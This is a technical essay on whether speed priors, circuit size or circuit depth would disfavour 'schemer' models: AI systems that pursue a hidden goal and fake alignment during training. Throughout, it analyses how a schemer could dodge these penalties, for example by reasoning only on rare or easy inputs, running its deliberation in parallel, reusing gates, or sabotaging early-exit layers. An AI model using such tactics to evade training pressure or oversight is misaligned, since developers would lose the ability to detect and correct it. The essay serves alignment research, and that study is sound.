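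So counting time doesn't by itself disfavour schemers. In the same post, Hubinger argues for a speed prior on the grounds that a schemer needs extra reasoning on top of the planning that both models do. That is a good reason to think a schemer takes more steps. Whether the penalty for those steps outweighs the reduction in program length from a simpler goal depends on the form of the time penalty and, if it is linear, on its coefficient. Hubinger raises a similar objection to his own argument, which is that once a prior also favours short programs, it is very hard to know whether the non-deceptive model's greater speed outweighs its additional length.

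### Schmidhuber's speed prior

Levin complexity gives each object a score. Jürgen Schmidhuber built a prior on the same idea to work out which computable universes are most likely, in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) and a separate 2002 paper. He started from the postulate that the total probability of everything that takes longer than t to compute should be inversely proportional to t.

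One way to sample from this prior is to toss a coin until it comes up heads. If that takes i tosses, the step limit for a random program starts at 2^i. Each time the computer reads another bit of the program, a further toss determines the bit and the limit halves. The prior probability of a string x is the probability that the output begins with x.

A long program is at a disadvantage twice in this procedure. The tosses have to produce exactly its l bits, which happens with probability 2^−l. The initial allowance also has to be at least 2^l × t, because it halves l times and t steps must remain, and the probability of such an allowance is about 2^−l / t. Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, prove that, up to a constant factor, Schmidhuber's prior is

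S_Fast(x) = sum of 2^(−2|p|) / t(p, x)

where the sum is over all programs p that print x, and t(p, x) is the time p takes to do so. They also propose a variant that counts length only once:

S_Kt(x) = sum of 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x)

Each term in the variant is 2 to the power of minus the program's Levin score, |p| + log₂ t. Weighting the two models in the running example this way makes the schemer 2^40 / 1.001 times as likely as the aligned model. Schmidhuber's original, the best-known speed prior, counts the 40-bit difference in length twice, so it makes the schemer about 2^80 / 1.001 times as likely. It would therefore favour this schemer far more strongly than an ordinary preference for short programs does.

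Filan and colleagues were the first to prove how well speed priors predict. In their setting, a predictor sees a sequence one bit at a time and has to guess the next bit. They compare a predictor based on S_Kt with one that knows the true source of the data. The source may be random, but it must be possible to calculate its probabilities, up to a constant factor, in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the sequence's length. After n bits, the expected extra loss of the S_Kt predictor is at most

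2D + 2√(L × D)

where L is the expected loss of the informed predictor and D grows no faster than log n. If the sequence isn't random, the informed predictor makes no errors, L is zero, and the S_Kt predictor makes at most about log n errors.

For Schmidhuber's original speed prior, Filan and colleagues prove the logarithmic bound only for deterministic sequences computable in polynomial time. The same method gives no useful bound for random sources, because the prior counts program length twice and so gives random-looking data much too little probability. They suspect that the stronger result is false for this prior, but leave the question open.

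The proof for S_Kt works because the penalty for running time is only logarithmic. A program that takes n^k steps has a penalty of k × log₂ n bits, which is very little compared with n bits of data, so S_Kt gives a reasonably fast source almost as much weight as Solomonoff's prior does. The same proof would not guarantee good prediction for a prior that added several bits for every step. Because the penalty is logarithmic, a schemer's extra reasoning also adds very little to its Kt complexity.

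Solomonoff's prior is impossible to calculate exactly, but a computer can approximate either speed prior as closely as one likes. The two speed priors also differ in how long this takes. For a string of n bits, the algorithms that Filan and colleagues give take time exponential in n for S_Fast and doubly exponential in n for S_Kt. If a program can compute the sequence in polynomial time, they take polynomial time for S_Fast and exponential time for S_Kt.

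No algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every string. If one could, a polynomial-time algorithm could also generate a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the one the predictor gives the higher probability. By the theorem, the predictor would make only about log n errors on this sequence, but it gets every bit wrong by construction.

### Worst-case and average running time

AI safety researchers use "speed prior" more broadly than Schmidhuber did. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger applies the term to a class of priors, including ones that combine program length with running time. The running time can be the maximum number of steps over all inputs or the average over a distribution of inputs.

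*Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (Colognese, 2022) argues for penalizing the average number of steps. A model can misbehave on easy inputs without affecting the maximum. Suppose we change the running example so that nine out of ten inputs are easy and take the aligned model 2,000 steps, while the rest still take 10,000. A schemer could do its 10 steps of extra reasoning on the easy inputs and skip them on the hard ones. Both models would then have a maximum of 10,000 steps, so a penalty on the maximum couldn't distinguish them, however large it was.

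The aligned model averages 2,800 steps and the schemer averages 2,809. With a linear penalty on the average, the aligned model scores better once the penalty per step exceeds 40/9 bits, or about 4.4. A logarithmic penalty adds only about 0.005 bits for the schemer's nine extra steps. Using the average fixes the problem with easy inputs, but it doesn't make a logarithmic penalty more effective against schemers. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) also defines the speed prior by the number of steps on an average input.

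Average running time has its own weakness, because reasoning on rare inputs hardly affects it. A schemer that did its task by default and reconsidered its strategy on only one input in a thousand would add 0.01 steps to the average. A linear penalty would then have to exceed 4,000 bits per step to favour the aligned model. Such a schemer might be hard to build, though, since it would need some way to recognize when to reconsider.

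A fixed-size network has a maximum amount of computation per input, but ordinary training doesn't penalize the average amount. Layers that aren't needed for easy inputs are therefore available for other reasoning. Colognese suggests two ways to penalize average computation. Developers could let a network run several passes on each task and penalize the average number of passes, or they could attach output layers to intermediate layers and reward the network for answering early. Colognese warns that an already deceptive model might sabotage its early layers so that it can compute for longer before answering.

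Penalizing computation makes a misbehaving program less likely, but whichever average is used, the fastest program that training can find may still misbehave. Colognese hopes that for every misbehaving program there is an honest one that does the same useful work and then does nothing where the other would misbehave, but the penalty can't select the honest program unless training can reach it.

### Why a speed prior needs a charge for length

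Penalizing extra reasoning by running time alone, ignoring length, generally doesn't give a proper prior over programs, because the probabilities have to add up to one. One can pad any program with code that never runs, in infinitely many ways, without changing its running time. If a program's weight depends only on its running time, all these padded programs have the same weight, so their total is infinite unless that weight is zero.

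One possible remedy is to use a computer that must read every bit of a program, as Filan and colleagues do. A program of l bits then takes at least l steps. The total weight is still infinite if a program that takes t steps has a weight of 1/t. Roughly 2^l programs read l bits and do little else, and together they contribute about 2^l / l, which grows without limit as l increases. A weight of 2^−t works on such a computer. Since t is at least l, the weights add up to at most the sum of 2^−l over all programs, which is at most one. But this prior also penalizes length, since every additional bit takes at least one step to read.

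Hubinger also concludes that, for Turing machines, speed alone doesn't give a usable probability distribution, so the prior has to include something like simplicity. Circuit size doesn't need a separate term for length, because the number of gates is already a kind of description length.

For programs, someone has to choose how heavily to penalise a computation step relative to a bit of program length. Hubinger regards this as a weakness of the case for speed priors. Showing that some speed prior disfavours schemers doesn't help much if nobody knows how to find that prior.

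Penalizing time very heavily isn't safe either. Hubinger points out that a strong enough penalty leads to a lookup table, which stores the answers to the training inputs and is useless on others. Weaker penalties can also lead to models that fail outside the training data. In one of Hubinger's examples, a model learns to predict how spheres bounce around in a cube, but in training the spheres mostly collide with their close neighbours. The shortest program has one rule for collisions between any two spheres. A faster program checks only neighbouring spheres, and it fails once the spheres start to mix. Hubinger replies, in defence of the speed prior, that sufficiently varied training data would solve this problem.

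The same difficulty arises in the running example. The aligned model beats the schemer only if the penalty per step is more than 4 bits. With a penalty that large, a program that saved 1,000 of the 10,000 steps by storing answers could be 4,000 bits longer and still score better than both models. To rule out lookup tables, Colognese proposes testing whether models generalize and rejecting those that don't. A commenter on his post replied that most models that passed would resemble the rejected ones, with just enough extra entries to pass.

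## Circuit size

Circuit size counts only gates. Both stored information and computation need gates, so this measure doesn't need a separate rule for converting running time into bits. The simpler of the two models is the one that needs fewer gates.

### Gates, wires and a small example

Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, define a Boolean circuit as a loop-free network of gates, each of which applies AND, OR or NOT to single bits. Every gate computes its output once per input, and wires carry that output to any number of later gates. The circuit size of a function f is the number of gates in the smallest circuit that computes it:

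size(f) = min { |C| : C(y) = f(y) for every input y }

Here |C| is the number of gates in the circuit C. Some authors count the inputs or the wires instead, which makes little difference.

One type of gate is enough to build any circuit. A NAND gate outputs 0 if both of its inputs are 1, and outputs 1 otherwise. The textbook chapter *Code as data, data as code* (2019) builds XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits a and b is 1, from four NAND gates:

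| Gate | Its inputs | a=0, b=0 | a=0, b=1 | a=1, b=0 | a=1, b=1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | a and b | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| v | a and u | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| w | b and u | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| output | v and w | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If XOR were a permitted gate, one gate would be enough. But five NAND gates can replace any two-input gate, so the choice of gates changes a function's circuit size by at most a factor of five. There is no such limit on how much the choice of description language can change a function's description length.

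The gates in an arithmetic circuit add and multiply numbers instead of combining bits. A neural network's forward pass is close to an arithmetic circuit with the weights as built-in constants, although it also needs gates for its activation functions. A layer with 100 inputs and 10 outputs takes 1,000 multiplications and 990 additions. Since computers store numbers as bits, each of these operations is itself a small Boolean circuit. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers by the method taught in school takes a few hundred gates.

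### Circuit size as a description length

One can write a circuit down by numbering its inputs and gates and listing where each gate gets its inputs. In the XOR circuit, a and b are 0 and 1, and the gates are 2 to 5. The list is (2, 0, 1), (3, 0, 2), (4, 1, 2), (5, 3, 4). The numbers are longer in a larger circuit, so each gate takes more bits to describe, and a circuit of s gates takes on the order of s log s bits.

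Frandsen and Miltersen (2005), in *Reviewing Bounds on the Circuit Size of the Hardest Functions*, give an exact limit. They turn the circuit into instructions for a machine that keeps its intermediate results in a stack. A "push" instruction copies an input or an earlier result to the top of the stack, and a gate instruction replaces the top two entries with its own output. Only the pushes need an address, and there are s + 1 of them, because each push adds an entry, each gate removes one, and one entry remains at the end. For n inputs, the whole list takes at most

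(s + 1) × (7 + log₂(n + s)) bits

With 1,000 inputs and 10 million gates, that is about 30 bits per gate.

A function with a small circuit therefore has a short description, but a function with a short description may have no small circuit. If a circuit is very repetitive, a program that generates it is a much shorter description than this list. Circuit size still counts every copy of a repeated part.

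### Most functions need enormous circuits

Claude Shannon used a similar count in 1949 to show that some functions need very large circuits. A function from n bits to one bit assigns 0 or 1 to each of 2^n inputs, so there are 2^(2^n) such functions. Small circuits have short descriptions, and there are too few short descriptions to cover all of these functions.

Most functions of n inputs need about 2^n/n gates, which for 20 inputs is about 52,000. There are 2^1,048,576 functions of 20 inputs, for example, but by Frandsen and Miltersen's limit, a circuit of up to 40,000 gates has a description of at most about 892,000 bits. So fewer than one function in 2^150,000 has a circuit that small.

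The Soviet mathematician Oleg Lupanov later showed that about 2^n/n gates are also enough for any function. His construction arranges the function's answers in a grid, with a row for each setting of the first k input bits and a column for each setting of the remaining n − k. It cuts the grid into horizontal bands of s rows, so each column within a band is a pattern of s bits.

For each band and each pattern, one part of the circuit checks whether the input's column has that pattern in that band. Another part checks whether the input's row is in the band and the pattern has a 1 there. The circuit outputs 1 if both checks succeed for some band and pattern. Most of the gates are in the column checks, which use one OR gate per column per band. Each of these gates handles s answers, so about 2^n/s are needed. Frandsen and Miltersen choose k close to 2 log₂ n and s close to n − 3 log₂ n, which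 makes the total about 2^n/n and keeps the other parts small by comparison.

Shannon's argument gives no example of a function that needs so many gates. For decades, the known lower bounds for specific problems of practical interest were only proportional to n. In November 2026, an OpenAI model proved that checking whether all the items in a list are different takes more than that. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the bound is n times a power of log n and the first of its kind to exceed linear growth. The original formal proof was for a different kind of network, but *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) formally proves that the bound carries over to Boolean circuits.

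There has been more progress on arithmetic circuits. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) discusses proofs by OpenAI and Anthropic that VP ≠ VNP, which means that some easily defined polynomials have no arithmetic circuits of polynomial size. But none of these results comes close to giving the exact circuit size of something as complicated as a trained model. The gate counts in the running example must therefore be assumed, as its bits are.

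### From programs to circuits

A program can run the same lines many times, but a circuit needs a new copy of the gates for each repetition. For example, a program can check whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones with a short loop that applies XOR to each bit in turn. A circuit needs a separate XOR for each bit after the first. At four NAND gates per XOR, the circuit needs 3,996 gates for 1,000 bits and about 4 million for a million bits, while the same program works for both.

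Unrolling a whole program is harder because a circuit's wires are fixed, while the memory location a program uses next can depend on its data. The first step is to rewrite the program so that it visits the same locations in the same order on every input. For a program that runs for T steps on a Turing machine, this increases the running time to about T log T steps. A small group of gates can then carry out each step, taking its inputs from the groups that last used the same locations. Arora and Barak conclude that the circuit needs at most a constant times T log T gates.

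Increasing T from 10,000 to 10,010 steps raises T log₂ T by about 147, so this limit on the circuit's size rises by about 147 times the constant. Under Levin complexity, the same ten steps added 0.0014 bits.

A circuit also has a fixed number of inputs, so a problem with inputs of every length needs a different circuit for each length. Together, these circuits can contain information that no program could compute. For instance, the circuit for length n could include one bit that records whether the nth program ever halts, and no single program can compute that bit for every n.

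Building a fact into a circuit need not add gates. If a circuit takes some piece of information as an input, replacing that input with a constant never makes the circuit larger. It can make the circuit smaller, because a NAND gate with a constant 0 among its inputs always outputs 1 and is no longer needed.

Circuit size also doesn't depend on how often the circuit needs a particular computation. A schemer that reconsiders its strategy on only one input in a thousand still needs all the gates for that reasoning, plus some to recognize when to use the result.

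### KT and circuit size

Allender, Buhrman and colleagues (2005), in *Power from Random Strings*, show that circuit size and KT, the measure that adds one bit per step, are polynomially related, which means that each is at most some fixed power of the other, apart from small terms. If we write KT(f) for the KT of the list of all f's outputs, then for n input bits and some constant c,

size(f) ≤ c × KT(f)² × (KT(f)² + n)

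KT(f) ≤ c × size(f)² × (log size(f) + log n)

The first inequality holds because unrolling the program gives a circuit with the program's description built in. The second holds because a program can store a description of the circuit and evaluate it gate by gate.

KT is related to circuit size because it counts running time in full. Allender and colleagues knew of no such relationship for K^t, the time-bounded measure. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (Monroe, 2026) also relates circuit size to KT, and it relates K^t to the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

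Allender and colleagues also relate Levin complexity and K to circuit size. Levin complexity is roughly circuit size when circuits can include gates that solve, without extra circuitry, the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. K is roughly circuit size with gates that solve the halting problem. Using K to compare a schemer with an aligned model is thus a little like letting both use a gate that can do any amount of reasoning.

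A polynomial relationship is too loose to determine which of two similar models is simpler. At one bit per step, the schemer's KT was 30 bits lower, but the aligned model could still have the smaller circuit without contradicting either inequality. Wyeth and Sturtivant (2023), in *A Circuit Complexity Formulation of Algorithmic Information Theory*, also suspect that KT and circuit size capture different ideas.

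### Lookup tables

A circuit can compare its input with every entry in a lookup table at the same time. For an n-bit input, checking one entry takes a tree of AND gates about log₂ n deep, and combining the results for 2^n entries takes a tree of OR gates n deep. With 100 input bits, the longest path through the circuit has about 110 gates. But for most functions of 100 bits, the smallest circuit has about 2^100/100 gates, or roughly 10^28.

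A strong penalty on the longest path therefore does little to discourage lookup tables. A penalty on the number of gates effectively rules out full tables, but not necessarily tables that cover only the training data. *Code as data, data as code* estimates that changing a circuit's answer on one input of n bits takes at most about 10n gates, or 1,000 gates per training example for 100-bit inputs. With fewer than 10,000 examples, such a table would be smaller than a model of 10 million gates, so a size penalty favours memorization when data are scarce.

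Circuit size can also favour shortcuts even when there is plenty of data. *Musings on the Speed Prior* mentions loops that a model unrolls only as many times as training requires. If no training example needs more than five repetitions, a circuit with five copies of the loop body is smaller than one with ten but fails on inputs that need six.

Still, Wyeth and Sturtivant prove that choosing the smallest circuit limits the number of mistakes. They consider a predictor that goes through all possible inputs in order and predicts each answer from the smallest circuits that fit the answers so far. If all of those circuits are wrong, the smallest circuit that fits the new answer as well must have at least one more gate. The number of such errors therefore can't exceed the circuit size of the true function. (Cases where the smallest circuits disagree with each other don't count as errors.)

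For a function with 100 input bits and a circuit of 10 million gates, the predictor makes at most 10 million such errors on about 10^30 inputs. This guarantees high average accuracy but gives little protection against scheming, since a schemer might need to misbehave only once.

### The running example in gates

Suppose each stored bit of a goal takes 10 gates and each step of reasoning takes 1,000 gates. Then the 10,000 steps that both models perform take 10 million gates.

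| | Shared steps | Goal | Extra reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 10,000,000 | 600 | 0 | 10,000,600 |
| Schemer | 10,000,000 | 200 | 10,000 | 10,010,200 |

The schemer uses 400 fewer gates than the aligned model for its goal but 10,000 more for its extra reasoning, so the aligned model is smaller by 9,600 gates. Here one step takes as many gates as 100 bits, far more than the 4 bits at which the two models would be the same size.

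The two models would be the same size if a step took 40 gates instead of 1,000, or if a stored bit took 250 gates instead of 10. With the original gate counts, they would be the same size if the schemer's goal were 1,000 bits shorter than the aligned model's. If it were 10,000 bits shorter, which is Hubinger's upper figure, the schemer would save 100,000 gates and easily be the smaller model.

Counting 10 gates per bit of the goal may overstate the schemer's advantage in circuit size. If the shared planner has an input with room for a 60-bit goal, either goal can be built in without extra gates, and the advantage could disappear. It would remain only if a planner that handles a shorter goal needs fewer gates.

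Counting new gates for all of the schemer's extra reasoning may overstate the size of its circuit. A program could call the same planner twice, once for the task and once to decide whether to comply, but a circuit can't use the same gates twice for one input. But the planner might do part of the extra reasoning in parallel with its other work. For instance, both models may need to predict how their answer will affect their score, and the schemer can also use that prediction to decide whether to comply.

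If the planner's existing gates do a share q of the extra reasoning, the schemer has 10,000 × (1 − q) − 400 more gates than the aligned model:

| Share of the extra reasoning done by existing gates | Smaller model |
|---|---|
| None | Aligned model, by 9,600 gates |
| Half | Aligned model, by 4,600 gates |
| 96% | Neither |
| All | Schemer, by 400 gates |

The aligned model must also need the shared gates. Its smallest circuit wouldn't contain gates that the task leaves idle, so if the schemer used them, they would still add to the schemer's circuit size. A fixed-size network contains those gates whether or not a model uses them.

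A schemer could also reuse gates that the task requires only on some inputs. It could use part of the planner for its extra reasoning on easy inputs and use that part for the task on hard ones. Switching one wire between two sources takes about three gates, so switching a part with 100 input wires would take about 300 gates, which is fewer than the 400 the schemer saves on its goal.

The schemer would need even fewer gates if it stored the conclusion that it should play along. At the 15 bits assumed earlier, the conclusion takes 150 gates. The schemer's goal and stored conclusion would then take 350 gates in total, making it 250 gates smaller than the aligned model. In this example, circuit size clearly penalizes a schemer only if it repeats its reasoning on every input and needs mostly new gates to do so. Whether the smallest circuit for a task can be deceptive is a separate question.

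### How much is left to tune

In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger regards circuit size as the best way to balance speed against simplicity, because it "uniquely doesn't have a tunability problem". He admits that it isn't clear why this balance would be the right one for preventing deception, though he knows of no strong reason why it wouldn't be.

I think this is right about which model is simpler, but not about how much more probable a prior makes it. There are finitely many functions on a fixed number of inputs, so almost any rule that gives smaller circuits more weight can be scaled into a probability distribution. If each extra gate halves a model's probability, the aligned model in the first table is 2^9,600 times as likely as the schemer. If the probability is proportional to one over the square of the size, the aligned model is only about 1.002 times as likely, and a slight preference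 for something else could outweigh that difference.

A prior over circuits instead of functions involves the same choice. Wyeth and Sturtivant show that the number of circuits with g gates grows faster than 2^g, so halving a circuit's weight for each extra gate doesn't give a finite total. They had in mind choosing a size g with probability 2^−(g+1), then choosing uniformly among circuits of that size. But they note that many other ways to spread probability over sizes are reasonable, and compare this freedom to the choice of programming language in Solomonoff induction. Defining a function's circuit size involves almost no choice, and a computer can in principle find it by going through all circuits in order of size.

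## Circuit depth and the steps that fit in one forward pass

A circuit's size is its total number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates in the longest chain where each gate needs the previous one's output. Gates that don't need each other's outputs can run at the same time. A forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers, and adding neurons to each layer hardly changes how many steps it can run in sequence.

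### What depth counts

The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path from an input to the output. The circuit depth of a function f is the smallest depth that any circuit for f can have:

depth(f) = min { gates on the longest path through C : C(y) = f(y) for every input y }

In the XOR circuit of the previous section, gates v and w both depend on u, and the output gate depends on v and w. The circuit has four gates but a depth of three, because v and w can run at the same time.

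The difference grows with the size of the problem. To check whether 1,000 bits contain an odd number of ones, a circuit can apply XOR to the bits one after another, which makes the longest path 2,997 NAND gates. It can also apply XOR to the bits in pairs, then do the same with the results until one bit is left. That takes 10 rounds, so the longest path has 30 gates. Both circuits have 3,996 gates in total.

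With one processor per gate, a computer could evaluate a circuit in time proportional to its depth. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) therefore treats depth as the least serial computation a function needs when parallel computation is unlimited.

Depth means little without a limit on size. The previous section's lookup table for 100-bit inputs has a depth of only about 110, even if the obvious way to compute the function takes a million steps in a row. Complexity theorists usually require a circuit's size to be polynomial in the input length n, which rules out full lookup tables.

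### What fits in a fixed number of layers

Most theorems about the depth of transformers involve a class of problems called TC0. A problem is in TC0 if polynomial-size circuits can solve it with a depth that doesn't depend on the input length n. The gates can have any number of inputs, and they include majority gates, which output 1 if most of their inputs are 1. If we allow only two-input gates, we have to replace each large gate with a small circuit, and the depth grows in proportion to log n. The class NC1 contains every problem that polynomial-size circuits of two-input gates can solve at this depth, including all of TC0.

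Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that one forward pass of a transformer stays within TC0. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) states the result for a transformer that has a fixed number of layers, reads a text of polynomial length, and stores each number in a number of bits proportional to log n. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that proofs of this type build a small circuit for each operation within a layer and then connect the circuits of successive layers. Since the number of layers doesn't depend on n, neither does the total depth.

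*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer stays within TC0 even if its width grows as a polynomial in n. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the bound to far more precise numbers than anyone uses in practice. The bound is about as tight as it could be, because transformers of polynomial width and logarithmic precision can solve every problem in TC0, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*.

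Deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph is probably outside TC0. *Let Me Think!* (2025) concludes that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a transformer of bounded depth and polynomial size probably can't do this directly.

Those assumptions still appear to be unproved, although AI systems settled several related problems in the autumn of 2026. None of the results announced so far is known to separate TC0 from NC1, or to separate P (the problems solvable in polynomial time) from NC (the problems solvable by polynomial-size circuits whose depth is at most a fixed power of log n). *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science that OpenAI had released by 7 October. Two of the titles mention circuits of depth three and depth five, but none announces either separation. OpenAI's November lower bound for matrix multiplication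 applies to the number of multiplications and divisions in arithmetic circuits, and Bill Gasarch points out in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that nobody has proved it for Boolean circuits. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) notes that proving that any problem is outside TC0 (in the version where a simple procedure generates the circuits) would immediately give a limit on transformers.

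In the same months, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a standard logic problem takes exponential time. This is a reason to be careful with widely believed conjectures. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) reports that the refutation lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and that he raised it to 96% after the proof of VP ≠ VNP. P ≠ NP was still open on 3 December, when Lance Fortnow wrote *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

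### Writing down intermediate steps

A language model that writes out its reasoning can use the results of earlier forward passes in later ones, but in theory a few written steps aren't enough to take it beyond TC0. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* proves this for any number of steps that grows only in proportion to log n. The model could then write only polynomially many texts, so a circuit can check them all in parallel, find the one in which the transformer would have produced every token, and output that text's answer. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) proves a similar result with a circuit only two gates deeper than the circuits for checking a single token.

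This statement is about growth and implies little about any particular model. Google's Gemma 3 models choose each token from a vocabulary of 262,144. Even three-token texts have about 1.8 × 10^16 possibilities, so nobody could build a circuit that checks them all.

Longer texts remove the limit even in theory. A model can evaluate any circuit with T gates, however deep, by writing the output of one gate per token. For each token, it only has to look up the gate's inputs and combine them. *Chain of thought empowers transformers to solve inherently serial problems* (2024), which Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite, proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve any problem that has polynomial-size circuits if it can write polynomially many tokens.

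### The depth of Gemma 3

None of these theorems gives a number for a particular network. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate one. For a network with S weights that computes the function f, they define

Depth(f) = min { longest path through C : C computes f and has size polynomial in S }

The circuits here work with real numbers stored at a fixed precision. A gate can add or multiply two numbers, take the larger or smaller of two, or apply a function, such as an activation function, to a single number. Each operation has a depth of 1. Adding n numbers takes a tree of additions with a depth of log₂ n, rounded up.

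Their first example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Its activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Part of the network | Operations on the longest path | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply, apply ReLU | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiply, add up four products (2), apply ReLU | 4 |
| Output | Multiply, add up four products (2) | 3 |

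The total depth is 9. If each hidden layer had 1,024 neurons, the two sums would each take 10 levels instead of 2. The depth would then rise to 25, while the number of weights between the hidden layers would rise from 16 to more than a million.

For Gemma 3, Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the calculation by hand, with help from a language model, for texts of up to T tokens:

| Model | Layers | Depth is at most | At the longest text |
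|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

The largest model has roughly 27 times as many weights as the smallest but is only 2.6 times as deep, and most of the extra depth comes from its additional layers. Doubling the length of the text adds just 8 to the depth of the 1B model, because attention combines information from all the tokens in parallel.

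In the 1B model, 22 of the 26 layers attend to at most 512 tokens at a time, and each of these has a depth of 169. Attention accounts for 71 and the feed-forward part, which processes each token separately, for 28. Four normalization steps account for 68, and two additions for the remaining 2. Much of the model's total depth of 4,490 is therefore used to keep numbers in a suitable range, so a chain of reasoning in one forward pass must be much shorter than 4,490 inferences.

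### Why these are upper bounds

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the longest path through the circuit defined by the network's design. A shallower circuit may compute the same function, but finding the true depth would require searching through all circuits that compute it, which is intractable.

Grouping additions together can lower a bound on circuit depth. Suppose a neuron multiplies six inputs by six weights, adds up the products and then adds a bias. The multiplication takes one level, the sum three and the bias one, for a depth of five. But a three-level tree can add eight numbers, so the bias can be included in the sum, which reduces the depth to four. An automatic calculator that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published often misses such savings. It gives a bound of 5,728 for the 1B model, about 28% more than the calculation by hand.

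The calculator needs only the network's architecture, not its trained weights, so a schemer and an aligned model with the same architecture get the same bound, even if one computes a function with a much shallower circuit. If some reasoning needs more than 4,490 operations in a row, the 1B model cannot do it in one pass, whatever its weights. Reasoning that needs fewer may still not fit, because the network performs its operations in a fixed order.

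For a single network, "polynomial in S" has no precise meaning either, since every finite circuit is smaller than some polynomial. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest basing practical decisions on circuits that experts consider reasonable. The size limit matters little for current transformers, though. The 1B model can take 32,768 tokens of 1,152 numbers each as input, about 38 million numbers in total, so a lookup table would be far deeper than the network.

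Other architectures can have much greater depth. In an ordinary transformer, information can move from a late layer back to an early one only by way of a written token, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues start counting again at each token. In a recurrent network, each token's activations also feed into the computation for the next token, so a chain of unwritten steps can run along the whole text. With L layers, T tokens and activations of D numbers, the depth grows as follows:

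- transformer: L × (log T + log D)
- recurrent network: (L + T) × log D

If we put in the 1B model's dimensions and ignore constant factors, the expression is about 680 for the transformer and about 360,000 for the recurrent network.

A model could also feed its last layer's activations back into the first layer instead of choosing a token. If people can't read those activations, 1,000 such rounds count as one computation about 1,000 times as deep as a single pass. Unlike readable memory, memory that stores unreadable activations between conversations removes the limit on this depth, because the model can load an old calculation, continue it and store it again any number of times.

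Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, have lower circuit depth. Their example uses about 11 billion of its 91 billion weights per token. The automatic calculator gives it a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. However, it also has 28 layers instead of Gemma's 48 and reads at most 512 tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mixture-of-experts design.

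### The running example in series and in parallel

To score the running example by depth, suppose the 10,000 steps that both models perform are a single chain. The schemer can add its 10 extra reasoning steps in series or in parallel with this chain.

In series, the schemer has to conclude that it should aim for a good score before it plans how to get one, so the chain has 10,010 steps. In parallel, the schemer starts planning for a good score right away, while other parts of the network check whether aiming for one still makes sense. The check finishes long before the plan does, so the longest path is the same as the aligned model's, apart from a gate or two to combine the results.

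| | Depth | Smallest cap under which it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Schemer, extra reasoning in series | 10,010 | 10,010 |
| Schemer, extra reasoning in parallel | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The extra reasoning matters only if it is serial and the network's depth falls in the ten-step gap. None of the four Gemma 3 bounds falls in that gap. If the steps were the operations that Brown-Cohen and colleagues count, neither model would fit in the three smaller networks, and both would fit within the bound for the largest.

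Parallel reasoning still adds to circuit size. By the gate counts from the previous section, the schemer's check takes 10,000 gates whether it runs before the planning or alongside it. In a real network, those gates take up width that the task might need.

The schemer's simpler goal hardly helps it when simplicity is measured by circuit depth. A network can store all the bits of a goal side by side and compare them with a situation at the same time. Combining the results of 60 comparisons takes a tree of AND gates with 6 levels, and combining 20 takes 5, so a lead of 40 bits in description length shrinks to at most one gate of depth. If training favoured shallow functions as such, the aligned model would have an advantage of at least nine steps over a schemer that reasons in series. But a fixed number of layers only limits the maximum depth and doesn't favour shallower functions within that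 limit.

How easily the extra reasoning fits depends on how much serial computation each step needs. Ten additions in a row take up about a seventeenth of one layer in Gemma 3 1B. An inference could well take a whole layer, because the model may have to retrieve a fact from its weights or from earlier in the text and combine it with what it has just concluded. Ten inferences in series would then use 10 of the 26 layers in the 1B model, or 10 of the 62 in the 27B model. A small network could plausibly run out of layers, and reasoning in parallel would then be a real advantage.

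### Does scheming need deep reasoning?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 result by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis on planning in Markov decision processes. In such a process, an agent repeatedly chooses an action, and chance then determines its next state and reward. Planning means finding the choices with the highest expected reward. An ordinary computer can do this in polynomial time, but low-depth circuits can't if widely believed conjectures hold. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one forward pass.

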